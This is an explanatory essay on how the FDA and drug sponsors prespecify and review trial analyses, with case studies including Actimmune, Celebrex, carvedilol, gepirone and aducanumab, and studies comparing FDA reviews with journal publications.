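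The sponsor can revise the plan even after the patients' results are in. Regulators and drug companies agree on common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose 1998 guideline on trial statistics, E9, allows changes after a *blind review*, in which statisticians look at the results without knowing who got which treatment. They may find that many more patients dropped out than expected and choose a better way to handle the missing data, but they cannot easily tell which method would favour the drug. The sponsor must lock the plan before it breaks the blind and should record the dates of both steps.

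This protection is weaker in a trial without blinding, such as RECORD. A sponsor could form an impression of how such a trial is going long before the official analysis, so it should settle the plan much earlier.

A plan fixed in advance can still contain a bad analysis. Carrying scores forward favoured the nausea drug Diclegis, and writing the method down beforehand would not have changed that. Prespecification stops the sponsor from choosing an analysis for its result, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the analysis is sensible. Sponsors and researchers also sometimes depart from their plans, although *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) found a changed primary endpoint in only 8 of 215 published cancer trials with available protocols.

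### Deciding which effect to estimate

Even a detailed plan can leave it unclear what the trial is supposed to measure. Suppose 200 patients take a drug, 200 take a placebo, and the trial staff assess all 400 after eight weeks. In the drug group, 40 patients stopped treatment early, mostly because of side effects, and 12 of them had still recovered by week eight. Of the 160 who continued, 104 recovered. In the placebo group, 20 stopped, of whom 6 recovered, and 81 of the other 180 recovered. No data are missing, but the drug's benefit depends on how the sponsor counts the patients who stopped.

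| How to count patients who stopped treatment | Recovered on drug | Recovered on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their condition at week eight | 58% | 43.5% | 14.5 points |
| As failures | 52% | 40.5% | 11.5 points |
| As if they had continued, and recovered as often as those who did | 65% | 45% | 20 points |

The three rows use different definitions of the drug's effect. The top row gives the effect of prescribing the drug, whether or not patients keep taking it. The middle row counts recovery as a success only if the patient could tolerate the treatment. The bottom row estimates what would happen if everyone continued, and it relies on a guess that is probably too optimistic, since patients with bad side effects may differ from the rest in other ways.

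A trial's *estimand* is the exact treatment effect it is meant to estimate. In E9(R1), an addendum to the guideline, the ICH asks sponsors to define the estimand before choosing a statistical method. The FDA published its version in May 2021. A sponsor has to state which treatments it is comparing, in which patients, on what outcome, and how it will summarise the difference, for instance as a gap between two percentages. It must also say how it will handle *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment begins and change what the outcome means or whether it exists. Examples are stopping the drug, switching to another medicine and dying.

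The ICH calls the approaches in the table, from top to bottom, the *treatment policy*, *composite* and *hypothetical* strategies. A sponsor may also count patients' results only while they are on treatment, or try to estimate the effect in patients who would tolerate the drug. The second of these is difficult because nobody knows which placebo patients would have tolerated the drug.

Defining the estimand also changes how a reviewer reads a sensitivity analysis. If two analyses estimate the same effect under different assumptions and disagree, the result is fragile, but analyses of different effects can disagree and both be right. This may explain some of the confusion over the nausea drug, because the extra analysis the FDA requested apparently estimated a different effect from the analysis of the primary endpoint.

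### What the FDA can do before the trial

The FDA has several opportunities to object before a confirmatory trial begins. A sponsor needs an active *investigational new drug application* to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States, and it must submit the protocol for each new trial to the FDA. After phase 2, sponsors usually meet with the FDA to discuss their confirmatory trials. The statistical reviewer can object at that meeting to the proposed outcome or the method for handling missing data, and the FDA records any agreements in official minutes.

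Since 1997 a sponsor has also had the right to ask for a more formal commitment, through a *special protocol assessment*. The sponsor sends the FDA the full protocol of a planned trial, with specific questions about the design, the outcome and the analysis. The agency aims to answer within 45 days. If the two sides agree, they put the terms in writing. Once the trial has started, the FDA can abandon the agreement only if it identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective. The sponsor risks losing the agreement if it departs from the protocol.

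An agreement with the FDA covers a trial's design but does not promise approval. In 2013 the FDA withdrew its agreement with the company Amarin on a trial of Vascepa, a drug derived from fish oil. The drug had lowered triglycerides, a type of blood fat, which was the agreed outcome. But trials of other drugs had meanwhile cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks in patients like those in Amarin's trial. Fixing the outcome in advance stopped Amarin from choosing a convenient one later, but it could not ensure that the outcome was still worth measuring.

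The FDA's guidance on multiple endpoints is not legally binding, but a sponsor that ignores it may pay for the whole trial before learning that the agency disagrees with its approach. The FDA also advises against presenting results from outside the prespecified tests on a drug's label in a way that implies a firm conclusion. Since the label largely determines what a company may advertise, a sponsor that hopes to promote its drug for better sleep has to include sleep in the prespecified tests.

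### Is 5 percent the right threshold?

These rules all protect a threshold that is only a convention. A strict threshold keeps useless drugs off the market, but it also delays or blocks some that work. If a disease kills most patients within a year, waiting for stronger evidence may do more harm than approving a drug that doesn't work.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, note that the usual error rates came to clinical trials from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Rejecting a sound batch of goods is a very different mistake from rejecting a good cancer drug. They propose weighting each kind of error by the harm it does to patients, then choosing the trial's size and threshold to minimise the total expected harm.

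A simplified calculation shows how this works. Take a trial that has an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that works, when the chance of passing a useless one is 2.5 percent. Suppose half the drugs that reach such trials work. If α is the chance of passing a useless drug and β the chance of failing a good one, the expected cost per drug is

½ × α × (cost of a wrong approval) + ½ × β × (cost of a wrong refusal).

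Without a larger trial, the regulator can lower α only by raising β. The table gives the values that minimise the total.

| Relative cost of the two errors | Best α | Resulting β |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approval 4.8 times as costly | 2.5% | 20% |
| Equally costly | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong refusal 5 times as costly | 20% | 2.4% |

For this trial, the usual threshold is the best choice only if approving a useless drug is almost five times as bad as refusing a good one. That may be reasonable for a mild condition with existing treatments, but it is hard to defend as a rule for all diseases.

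*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the published version of the full analysis, uses American data on the burden of 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the usual 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so by this standard the FDA is too lenient there. The earlier working paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, gave 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 percent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

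These numbers depend heavily on the share of tested drugs that work, which a looser threshold would probably lower. A sponsor with a useless drug currently has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a single trial. With a threshold of 25 percent, the chance would be 1 in 4, and many more weak drugs would be worth testing. In the simplified trial above, if only one drug in five works, about half of those that pass at 25 percent would be useless, compared with about one in nine at 2.5 percent. Patients and doctors would have trouble telling which half, because few people will join a placebo trial of a drug they can already get.

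Separate thresholds would also give companies and patient groups something to lobby over. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (2026), Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek warn that uncertain procedures deter companies from doing research and that opaque ones expose the FDA to political pressure, though they were not replying to this proposal. A single threshold is crude, but everyone knows it in advance. A published threshold for each disease would be just as predictable, though, once the FDA had set it.

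The FDA is also less rigid than the 5 percent rule suggests. When it requires two successful trials, a useless drug's chance of passing both is 2.5 percent of 2.5 percent, or 1 in 1,600. Accepting one trial for a serious disease therefore loosens the standard far more than most changes to the threshold would. The agency can also accept an outcome that appears sooner, such as a shrinking tumour. But it makes these allowances case by case, so it is harder to see how much risk it has accepted.

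I think the objection is a good argument against using one threshold for every disease, but it doesn't justify letting a sponsor choose its outcome or threshold after seeing the results. Isakov and colleagues want the regulator to weigh the costs when it designs the trial.

### Bayesian trials

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on *Bayesian* methods would allow some sponsors to set aside the usual false positive rate. In these methods, the sponsor starts with a *prior*, a statement of how likely various sizes of effect are given earlier evidence, and updates it with the trial's data. The result is a probability that the drug works, which a p-value does not provide.

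Suppose a drug works in adults and the sponsor tests it in children. The children's recovery rate is 8 percentage points higher on the drug, with a standard error of 5 points, which gives a p-value of 0.11. If the analysis ignores the adult results, the probability of a benefit is 94.5 percent. If the sponsor uses the adult results as a prior, centred on a benefit of 10 points with a standard deviation of 6, the probability rises to 98.9 percent. A sceptical prior, centred on no benefit with the same standard deviation, lowers it to 89 percent. If the FDA required 97.5 percent, the trial would succeed only with the prior based on adults.

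That prior also raises the false positive rate. If the drug did nothing in children, the trial would have about a 12 percent chance, instead of 2.5 percent, of reaching a probability of 97.5 percent. The sponsor could bring the rate back down by requiring a higher probability, but in this simple example the children's result would then have to be exactly as strong as in an ordinary trial, so the adult data would not help.

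Gelman and colleagues describe the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials as a major break with the past, because the agency no longer insists on controlling the false positive rate when the prior contains real information. The sponsor and the agency can agree on another criterion, possibly one that weighs the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of refusing an effective one. Isakov and colleagues wanted something close to this. But Więcek noted in a blog post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), that the draft covers this option in one very general paragraph, and he doubted that anyone could build a trial on it.

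A sponsor that uses Bayesian methods has one more choice to fix in advance, the prior, because it could otherwise pick one that favors its product. According to the FDA's summary, its draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) asks sponsors to specify and justify the prior in the protocol, show how much it influences the result, and submit the details before the trial begins.

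## What happens to claims built on analyses chosen afterwards?

A sponsor whose trial misses its primary endpoint still has data on hundreds of patients and can usually find something encouraging in them. The FDA normally asks for a new trial to test that finding. This can take years, so sponsors often argue, sometimes correctly, that their existing evidence is good enough.

### A survival claim in lung fibrosis

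Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to five years of diagnosis. In October 2000 the company InterMune began a confirmatory trial of interferon gamma-1b, which it already sold as Actimmune for two rare diseases. *A placebo-controlled trial of interferon gamma-1b in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Raghu, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reported the results for 330 patients. The drug did not significantly affect the primary endpoint, which was the time until a patient's disease progressed or the patient died. The disease progressed in 46.3 percent of patients on the drug and 51.8 percent on placebo (p = 0.5), according to BioCentury's *Actimmune misses hurdle, but gains gold* (2002).

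Fewer patients had died on the drug, though. Survival was one of nine secondary endpoints, and the difference had a p-value of 0.084, according to Schachtman Law's *United States of America v. W. Scott Harkonen, MD*, a post on a lawyer's blog. InterMune's chief executive, the physician Scott Harkonen, asked his staff, who already knew which patients had taken the drug, to analyze the data further. Among patients with mild to moderate disease, they found a 70 percent reduction in deaths, with a p-value of 0.004, according to Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen*.

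The table shows the deaths in the whole trial and in this subgroup. Subtracting one from the other gives the last row.

| Patients | Deaths on interferon | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 16 of 162 (10%) | 28 of 168 (17%) |
| Mild to moderate disease | 6 of 126 (5%) | 21 of 128 (16%) |
| Everyone else | 10 of 36 (28%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |

Among the sicker patients, a larger share died on the drug than on placebo. The numbers are small and the difference could easily be due to chance, but the large benefit in the other patients depends partly on leaving these deaths out.

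Under the Bonferroni method, InterMune's p-value of 0.004 would be statistically significant only if the company had run no more than 12 tests. The trial started with ten planned endpoints, so three subgroup analyses would have exceeded that limit. The result also depended on which patients were in the subgroup. According to a passage that Schachtman Law quotes, the journal article included 143 placebo patients rather than 128 and gave a p-value of 0.02.

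InterMune took the subgroup result to the FDA in late August 2002. The agency's medical reviewers told Harkonen that the data were not sufficient for approval and that only further testing could show whether the drug delayed death. On 28 August the company issued a press release headlined "InterMune Announces Phase III Data Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF". *United States of America v. W. Scott Harkonen* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2009) summarises the indictment that followed. American doctors may prescribe a drug for a use the FDA has not approved, so patients still received Actimmune for lung fibrosis. Sales of the drug, mostly for that disease, rose from $11 million in 2000 to $141 million in 2003, although some of that growth came before the press release. A year's treatment cost about $50,000, according to the Department of Justice.

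InterMune ran the second trial, INSPIRE. *Effect of interferon gamma-1b on survival in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (King, Albera and colleagues, 2009) reports that it enrolled 826 patients with mild to moderate disease and made survival the primary endpoint. The trial had a 90 percent chance of detecting a halving of the death rate, a smaller effect than the one in the press release. At the second planned interim analysis, 15 percent of patients on the drug had died, compared with 13 percent on placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.15, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.71, and InterMune stopped the trial. The interval is consistent with a modest benefit or considerable harm, but not with a 70 percent reduction in deaths.

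Before INSPIRE, a meta-analysis of 390 patients had also found fewer deaths on the drug. But it included all the patients from the trial that had suggested the idea, and they made up most of the 390, so it added little independent evidence. INSPIRE took more than three years from screening its first patients to stopping. An AI research agent can often repeat an experiment on fresh data in days, so asking a developer to confirm a surprising result would be a much smaller demand than asking a drug company for another trial.

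A jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud over the press release in 2009 but acquitted him of misbranding the drug. He received three years' probation and a $20,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction, as The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Conviction and Sentence in InterMune Pharmaceutical Marketing Fraud Case* (2013) reports. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Schachtman Law's *The (Clinical) Trial by Franz Kafka* (2012) calls his crime "bad statistical practice", and some scientists worried that the government might prosecute researchers for how they interpret their data. The numbers in the press release were real, but the word "demonstrating" was a problem, as was the failure to say how InterMune had found the subgroup.

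### Six months of a longer trial

Arthritis patients who take painkillers such as ibuprofen for years sometimes develop bleeding or perforated ulcers. The makers of celecoxib, sold as Celebrex, hoped to show that it was safer for the stomach. Their Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study, or CLASS, compared it with two older painkillers, ibuprofen and diclofenac, in about 8,000 patients.

In September 2000, Fred Silverstein and colleagues published results in *JAMA* from the first six months of treatment. Serious ulcer complications occurred at an annual rate of 0.76 percent on celecoxib and 1.45 percent on the older drugs (p = 0.09). When Silverstein's team also counted ulcers that caused symptoms but no complications, the rates were 2.08 and 3.54 percent (p = 0.02). Most readers took this as good evidence that celecoxib was safer.

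FDA reviewers had the protocols and the complete data. CLASS consisted of two trials, one for each older drug, and both ran for more than six months. The prespecified outcome was ulcer complications alone, over the whole study, and by that measure celecoxib was not significantly better than either drug. Peter Jüni and colleagues pointed out in the *BMJ* in 2002 that almost all the ulcer complications in the second half of the trials had occurred in patients on celecoxib.

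The gastroenterologist who had written a favourable editorial for *JAMA* found out about the later data in February 2001, as a member of the FDA's advisory committee. The FDA kept the standard ulcer warning on celecoxib's label.

The authors defended the six-month cutoff by pointing to patients who had dropped out. People who got stomach pain on diclofenac tended to stop taking it, and they were probably the ones most likely to develop an ulcer later. The patients who stayed on diclofenac would then have been unusually resistant to ulcers, making the later comparison unfair to celecoxib. This worry is reasonable, like the one about missing patients in the Diclegis trial. But more than 40 percent of patients had already stopped treatment by six months, so the early comparison had the same problem. The authors could have reported the full results and explained why they trusted the first six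 months more.

Celecoxib may well be easier on the stomach. In PRECISION, a trial of about 24,000 patients published in 2016, patients taking a moderate dose of celecoxib had significantly fewer serious gastrointestinal problems than those taking ibuprofen or naproxen. The FDA's reviewers were still right about CLASS, because it had not shown this advantage for the outcome and period specified in its protocols.

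### Carvedilol and an unplanned fall in deaths

Doctors once avoided giving beta blockers, which slow the heart, to patients with heart failure. In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham tested one of them, carvedilol, in a programme of four American trials. Two of the trials had patients' ability to exercise as their primary endpoint, and carvedilol did not significantly improve it in either. A third trial, in patients with mild heart failure, had progression of the disease as its primary endpoint, and carvedilol significantly slowed it.

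The safety monitoring committee stopped the programme early because far fewer patients were dying on carvedilol than on placebo. Milton Packer and colleagues reported the combined results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 1996. Deaths occurred in 31 of 398 patients on placebo (7.8 percent) and 22 of 696 on carvedilol (3.2 percent). The estimated reduction in the risk of death was 65 percent. None of the four trials had named mortality as its primary endpoint.

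A simple comparison of those deaths gives a p-value of about 0.0006, which would survive a Bonferroni correction for 80 tests. Finding such a result by chance would take a great deal of searching. But there were only 53 deaths, and most patients had been in the trials for little more than half a year. Seven other patients had died during a run-in period, before random assignment, when everyone took carvedilol. Adding all seven to the carvedilol group raises the p-value to about 0.01. This adjustment is too harsh, because some of those patients would have gone on to placebo, but it shows how much the result depended on a handful of deaths.

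The FDA's advisory committee was divided over the evidence in May 1996 and voted against recommending approval. By the time it met again in February 1997, a trial in Australia and New Zealand had found fewer deaths and hospital stays on carvedilol, again without an improvement in exercise. This time the committee recommended approval, and the FDA approved the drug that May. The first label for heart failure included a claim that carvedilol slowed the progression of the disease, as measured by cardiovascular deaths, hospital stays and the need for other heart drugs, but no separate claim about survival.

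Later trials confirmed the benefit. COPERNICUS enrolled 2,289 patients with severe heart failure and had mortality as its primary endpoint. In that trial, 190 patients died on placebo and 130 on carvedilol. Carvedilol reduced the risk of death by 35 percent, a little over half the original estimate. In large trials, two other beta blockers, bisoprolol and metoprolol, reduced the risk by about a third. The first estimate was probably too high, as estimates from trials that stop early tend to be, although the patients also differed between trials.

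### When may an unplanned finding count?

Two biostatisticians argued about carvedilol in the journal *Controlled Clinical Trials* in 1999. Lloyd Fisher, of the University of Washington, thought the FDA was right to approve it. Lemuel Moyé, of the University of Texas, had served on the advisory committee and thought the mortality result should not have carried so much weight.

Fisher saw hypothesis testing as a useful guard against error, but not a complete account of how to learn from data. A reviewer should also ask how strong the result is, whether it is consistent across trials, and what is known about similar drugs. He also thought death deserved special treatment. If more patients had died on carvedilol, no regulator would have ignored the deaths just because the protocol named exercise as the outcome. It seems odd to take an unplanned analysis of deaths seriously only when it counts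 against a drug. And if the drug works, some patients given placebo in another trial will die who could have lived.

Moyé objected that a trial that allots its whole 5 percent false positive allowance to exercise, and fails, has none left for mortality. If the committee then accepts the mortality result because it is striking, the true false positive rate is above 5 percent by an unknown amount. Correcting the p-value doesn't fully solve this, because the size of the effect is unreliable too. Outcomes chosen after seeing the data tend to be ones where chance has made the effect look better than it is. Moyé wanted researchers to treat such findings as ideas for the next trial.

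Heart failure research soon produced examples that supported his side. In ELITE, a trial designed mainly to compare effects on the kidneys, 4.8 percent of patients died on losartan and 8.7 percent on an older drug, captopril, with a p-value of 0.035. ELITE II, which had more than four times as many patients, found slightly more deaths on losartan, though the difference could be due to chance. Fisher's approach could have rejected the ELITE result, because a p-value of 0.035 would not be significant after correcting for even two tests.

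Amlodipine is a harder case for his argument. In the PRAISE trial, deaths were 46 percent lower with amlodipine among heart failure patients without coronary artery disease (p < 0.001), and the investigators had planned to look at these patients separately. A second trial in 1,654 such patients found no benefit. A strong p-value therefore isn't enough to tell in advance whether a finding will hold up, as carvedilol's did. Encouraging results from other beta blockers did support the carvedilol finding, but hopeful researchers can usually find some evidence of that kind.

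A sponsor can avoid much of the disagreement by dividing the permitted error among outcomes in advance, as Moyé himself recommended. If SmithKline Beecham had set aside 4 percent for exercise and 1 percent for deaths across all four trials, the mortality result would have counted without any argument, though the test for exercise would have been slightly stricter.

Another carvedilol trial, CAPRICORN, showed that the division can also go wrong. It tested the drug after heart attacks, and its primary endpoint was originally death from any cause. Deaths were rarer than expected, so while the trial was running the investigators moved most of the 5 percent to a combination of death and hospital stays for heart problems, leaving 0.5 percent for death alone. The combination showed no significant effect. Deaths fell from 15 to 12 percent, with a p-value of 0.03, which met the original 5 percent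 threshold but not the new 0.5 percent one. The FDA still approved the drug for this use in 2003.

Moyé has the better general rule, because reviewers who follow it don't have to guess which surprising results are real. The case for exceptions depends on how much harm repeating the study would do. Repeating the placebo trial of carvedilol meant leaving some patients without a drug that probably saved lives, so reasonable people disagreed about it. Few findings about AI systems would be that harmful to retest.

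### What doctors read and what the FDA saw

These cases are famous because they were controversial, so they are weak evidence of how often a claim changes between the sponsor's plan and the published paper. Several groups have tried to measure this by comparing FDA reviews with journal articles about the same trials.

The best-known comparison of FDA reviews with journal articles is a 2008 study by Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues. It covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51 percent) positive, and journals had published all but one of these. Of the other 36, journals published 3 as not positive and 11 as if they were positive, while 22 were never published. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94 percent) appeared positive. The drugs' average effect was also about a third larger in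 the journals than in the FDA reviews.

In 2022, Turner and colleagues repeated their analysis with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive. Of the other 15, journals published 7 as not positive and 2 as positive, and 6 remained unpublished. Publishing 7 of 15 as not positive is a large improvement on the 3 of 36 in the earlier analysis. New rules on registering trials and posting results probably helped, but comparing older and newer drugs can't separate the rules' effect from that of other changes over the same years.

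Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008), in *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, looked beyond psychiatry to 164 trials of 33 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002. Journals had published 128 of the trials. The figures here follow Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2009), *Correction*, which changed three numbers in the results. The FDA's reviews of the published trials listed 179 primary outcomes. The articles included 138 of these, left out 41, and added 17 that the reviews had not listed as primary. Of the 17 added outcomes, 15 favoured the drug.

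The articles were more likely to omit outcomes that did not favour the drug. They left out 20 of those 43 outcomes (nearly half), compared with 21 of the 136 that were favourable or of unknown significance (about 15 percent). Conclusions changed less often. Where both the FDA review and the article stated a conclusion, 9 of 99 differed, and in all nine the article's was more favourable to the drug. If we include cases where one source gave no clear conclusion, 34 of 36 changes favoured the drug.

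Rising and colleagues could not tell why an outcome had changed. The sponsor might have swapped a disappointing outcome for a better one, or the authors might have changed the original outcome because the FDA criticised it. The study also took the primary outcomes from the FDA's reviews, not from the original protocols. It covered only drugs that the agency had approved, so it can't show whether unsuccessful drugs have a better or worse record in the journals.

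A later study did not find this bias. Amarilyo, Furst and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements and Discrepancies between FDA Reports and Journal Papers on Biologic Agents*, compared reports on eight drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. They looked at the share of patients who improved by at least 20 percent on a standard set of symptoms and tests. The FDA reports and journal papers gave different results for 24 of 61 comparisons between a dose of a drug and its control group. The drug looked better in the FDA's report in 15 of these and in the journal in 9.

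Most of the differences had ordinary explanations. In nine cases, one source counted everyone assigned to a treatment and the other left some people out. Six came from excluding other patients, such as those at hospitals the FDA had disqualified, and another six came from rounding. The last three were left unexplained. The two sources also differed on how many patients left because of side effects in 28 of 55 results, again in both directions. In one trial of the drug anakinra, the FDA's count for the placebo group was 24 and the journal's was 6.

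This is reassuring about the published numbers. But Amarilyo and colleagues always compared the same measure of benefit in both sources, so they could not have detected a sponsor replacing one outcome with another, as Rising and colleagues had. The arthritis drugs also worked well in most trials, and all but one of the 34 trials were published in a journal. A sponsor has much less reason to search for a favourable analysis when the planned one succeeds. Antidepressants fail in about half of their trials, so their sponsors are tempted far more often.

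All these comparisons treat the FDA's account as the standard. That makes sense for checking whether a published analysis was the planned one, because the agency usually has the protocol and the data. But the comparisons do not prove that the FDA judged the drugs correctly, and none of the studies tested whether its review led to better decisions. They do show that peer review, in which reviewers normally see only what the authors send them, often fails to catch a changed outcome.

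Three recent cancer drugs show what else a reviewer with the data can find. Craven (2025), in *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data*, reports on an article by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences. In a trial of olaparib for prostate cancer, the FDA saw signs that patients without certain BRCA gene mutations might do worse on the drug, and it restricted the approval to patients with those mutations. Readers of the published paper could not have seen this. With sotorasib, for lung cancer, the agency found that investigators who knew which patients had received the drug tended to read scans in its favour. With ciltacabtagene autoleucel, a cell therapy, it noticed more early deaths among patients assigned to the treatment. The researchers picked these examples to support their argument, so they don't show how common such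 problems are.

Doctors who never read the FDA's reviews get little benefit from them. The agency posts its reviews of approved drugs online, but they are long and hard to search. The researchers wanted regulators to publish their analyses in academic outlets. Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, told Craven that it might be better to have the National Library of Medicine index the reviews, so that anyone searching for evidence on a drug would find them.

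### When the FDA argues post hoc

The FDA has itself been accused of choosing an analysis after the results were known, in the case of the antidepressant gepirone. Several companies had run 13 trials of the drug between them over the decades, and two were clearly positive. The agency rejected it in 2002, 2004 and 2007, but the sponsor, Fabre-Kramer, kept appealing.

The argument was largely about which of the other trials counted against the drug. Approved antidepressants so often fail to beat a placebo that the FDA asks sponsors to include an approved drug in the trial as a third group. If the approved drug beats the placebo and the new drug doesn't, the FDA calls the trial "negative" and counts it against the new drug. If neither drug beats the placebo, the FDA calls the trial "failed" and disregards it, on the theory that the trial couldn't have detected any antidepressant's effect.

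FDA reviewers reanalysed four of gepirone's unsuccessful trials using an outcome that was not the primary endpoint. On this outcome, the approved drugs looked significantly better than gepirone in two trials that had counted as failed, which the reviewers took as evidence that gepirone didn't work. At a meeting of the FDA's advisers in December 2015, some members complained that this looked like cherry picking and that sponsors would not be allowed to do it, according to Pink Sheet's *Defining 'Substantial Efficacy'*. The committee still voted 9 to 4 that the sponsor had not provided substantial evidence of effectiveness.

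The complaint was partly justified. Reviewers have to be free to try unplanned analyses when looking for weaknesses, or sensitivity analysis would be impossible, and these analyses can legitimately raise doubts about a claim. But here the reviewers used one to turn trials that the FDA would normally disregard into evidence against the drug. That is itself a claim, and it should be treated with the same suspicion as any other claim based on an unplanned analysis.

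Janet Woodcock, then the head of the FDA's drug centre, agreed with the critics on this point. John Jenkins, who ran the office responsible for new drugs, had sided with the sponsor in early 2016, and Robert Temple, one of the agency's most senior reviewers, had appealed to her. In the FDA's *Center Director Decisional Memo*, she refused to reclassify a trial based on anything except its primary endpoint and planned analysis. She also set aside four trials that companies had stopped early for business reasons. That left two positive trials and four negative ones, one of which tested whether the drug prevented relapse.

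The table shows why the count mattered so much. It gives the chance of exactly two successes for three kinds of drug: a useless one with a 2.5 percent chance of passing any one trial, a weak one with a 20 percent chance, and a typical antidepressant with a 50 percent chance.

| Trials counted | Useless drug | Weak drug | Typical antidepressant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six Woodcock counted | 0.8% | 25% | 23% |
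| All 13 | 3.7% | 27% | 1.0% |

Gepirone's results in six trials fit a typical antidepressant much better than a useless drug, but its results in all 13 fit a useless drug better. Both sets of results fit a drug with a weak effect far better than a useless one. The calculation is rough because it treats trials that stopped early as if they had finished and ignores how strong each result was.

Woodcock disliked counting trials, because two trials with nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of the 5 percent threshold. She preferred to combine the data in a meta-analysis. The FDA's statisticians had run many meta-analyses, and none suggested that both positive trials were flukes in the population gepirone was meant for. The effect might, however, be smaller than that of some other antidepressants. She ruled for the sponsor in August 2016, overruling the reviewers, as the FDA's leaders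 later did with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The FDA approved gepirone in September 2023.

Opinion on the decision is still divided. The psychiatrist David Pickar told PsychiatryOnline, "It took a while, but the FDA eventually got it right." Turner and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Psychiatry* in June 2026 that the FDA had approved the drug despite "serious doubts" about its efficacy (quoted in The People's Pharmacy). *When two positive trials outweigh a dozen negatives* (2026), epocrates' summary of the article, notes that American regulations give no explicit rule for weighing many negative trials against a few positive ones. A sponsor must correct for testing ten outcomes in one trial but faces no formal correction for running ten trials.

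## What happens when the reviewers are overruled or mistaken?

FDA reviewers only make recommendations, so Janet Woodcock could approve gepirone over her reviewers' objections. The agency publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves, so outsiders can count how often its staff disagree and sometimes learn later who was right.

### How often reviewers disagree

For *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (2020), MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues read the files on all 174 new drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2015. They found at least one disagreement in 42 files, about a quarter. Most were about the terms of approval, such as a safety warning or a follow-up study. In 12 files (7 percent), staff disagreed about whether to approve the drug at all.

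The people closest to the data were the most likely to object. Medical reviewers opposed approval in five of the six approval disputes they took part in, statistical reviewers in three of four, and division directors in one of nine. Since the study covered only approved drugs, everyone in it who opposed approval was overruled, and it can't show how often a sceptical reviewer persuades a director to reject a drug. In 11 of the 12 files, the FDA attached a condition to the approval, either a further study or a programme to manage the drug's risks.

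Sometimes the agency itself changes its mind. In a study described in HealthDay's *Precedent Needed for FDA Approval Decisions When Evidence Lacking* (2021), Perrine Janiaud of Stanford University and her colleagues, some of them FDA statisticians, examined applications submitted between 2013 and 2018. Endpoints News' *When efficacy is borderline* reports that 22 of 912 applications needed another round of review mainly because the FDA doubted that the drug worked well enough. In seven of the 22, the FDA later approved the drug on a new interpretation of the same evidence. In eight, a division director approved the drug although some issues remained unresolved.

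The seven reversals aren't necessarily bad decisions, since a second look at the same data can correct a mistake. It is more worrying that, according to Janiaud's team, none of the decisions cited the reasoning in an earlier one, and some changed when a different division took over the application. In two cases, the sponsor helped its application by reminding the FDA of its earlier decisions, which gives companies with good archives an advantage. The team wanted the FDA to build a searchable database of its decisions and to expect officials to cite them.

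The FDA sometimes approves drugs that missed a primary endpoint. HealthDay (2023) reported that 21 of 210 new drugs approved from 2018 to 2021 had pivotal trials, the main trials behind an application, that failed on at least one primary endpoint. Some of those trials had several primary endpoints and may have succeeded on others.

### Two aducanumab trials, stopped halfway

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 its sponsor, Biogen, began two confirmatory trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with the same design. Together they enrolled 3,285 patients in the early stages of the disease, who got a high dose, a low dose or a placebo for 18 months. The primary endpoint was the change in a dementia score called CDR-SB, which runs from 0 to 18 and rises as patients get worse.

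Biogen had planned a *futility analysis* halfway through the trials, to stop them if they had little chance of success. The analysis estimated each trial's *conditional power*, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials, announcing that they had met the criteria for futility.

Scott Emerson (2022), in *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*, criticises almost every part of this futility analysis and would have discarded it entirely. Emerson is an emeritus professor of biostatistics at the University of Washington who had taken part in the FDA's public meeting on the drug. Biogen assumed that future patients in both trials would do as well as the average of the two trials so far, so poor results in ENGAGE lowered the forecast for EMERGE. Biogen had also raised the high dose in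 March 2017 for patients with a gene variant called ApoE4. The patients who had finished by the halfway point had enrolled early, so they had spent less time on the larger dose. If the drug worked better at that dose, their results would make the forecast for the remaining patients too pessimistic.

He also notes that Biogen didn't have to follow the rule, and that 15 to 20 percent more information had arrived by the time it stopped the trials. When Biogen analysed all the data collected before the announcement, EMERGE turned out to have succeeded.

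| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.74 points | 1.56 points |
| High dose compared with placebo | 0.39 less worsening (p = 0.012) | 0.03 more worsening (p = 0.83) |
| Low dose compared with placebo | 0.26 less worsening (p = 0.09) | 0.18 less worsening (not significant) |

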